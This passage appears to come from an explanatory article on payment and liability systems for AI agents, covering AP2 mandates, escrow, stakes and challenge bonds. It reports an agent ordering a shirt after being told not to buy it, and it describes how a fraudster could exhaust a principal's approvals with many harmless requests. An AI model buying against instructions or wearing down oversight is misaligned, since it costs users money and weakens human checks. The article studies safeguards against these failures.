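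The furniture maker could use a spending mandate to cap the fee at $200. If the stranger tried to charge $300, the signed record would help the company show that it hadn't agreed to this. But if the advertisements brought in no customers, the record would show only that the company had authorised the $200, and the stranger might even use it as proof of a valid payment. The mandate also wouldn't stop the agent from giving away the customer list.

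*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that AP2 has no way to check the quality of the work, hold payment in escrow, release it in stages or recover it afterwards. An agent that wants these protections has to combine AP2 with something else, such as an ERC-8183 escrow program or one of x402's refundable payments.

Disputes can arise even when a purchase stays within a spending limit. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop records the order, the payment service records the charge, and the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

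To settle such cases, the companies would need a shared way to identify the user, the agent and the task, and to check the task's limits before each action. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the American standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority. But it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

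### Stakes in *Intelligent AI Delegation*

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a broader system for agents that give work to one another. The agent doing the work posts a stake before it starts. The system treats the work as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

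Under this plan, the furniture maker would have to put up $450 of its own to challenge the stranger, which makes sense only if it is at least half sure it will win. A customer without much spare money might not be able to challenge a large stake. Acceptors should therefore check how much they would have to put up for a challenge before they ask for a bigger stake.

Tomašev and colleagues would also have agents split any task whose result is too hard to check, and keep splitting until someone can verify each piece. The promise of $50 million in orders could become a series of monthly sales targets, each with its own stake. But this wouldn't help if nobody could ever observe whether a promise was kept.

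The stranger might hire another agent to place the advertisements. In the proposal, the stranger remains responsible to the furniture maker for that agent's mistakes and must recover its own losses from the agent. For long chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The furniture maker could then demand one stake from the stranger without investigating everyone the stranger hired.

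Too many requests for approval could weaken this protection. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who are constantly asked for approval may start giving it without much thought. A fraudster could exploit this by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one, so an agent should ask its principal only when the risk justifies it.

Tomašev and colleagues also sketch a message that an agent could use to bid for a job. In their example, a coding agent asks for $5 and offers a 50-cent "reputation bond". If the customer paid in advance, a fraudulent agent that lost the bond would still be $4.50 ahead. If the $5 were held in escrow instead, the bond would deter fraud only if the arbiter caught more than about 91% of false claims, ignoring holding costs. The numbers are meant to illustrate the format, and the agent may also have a reputation to lose. But a purchasing agent that checked only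 whether a bid included a bond would accept this one, even though the bond offers little protection.
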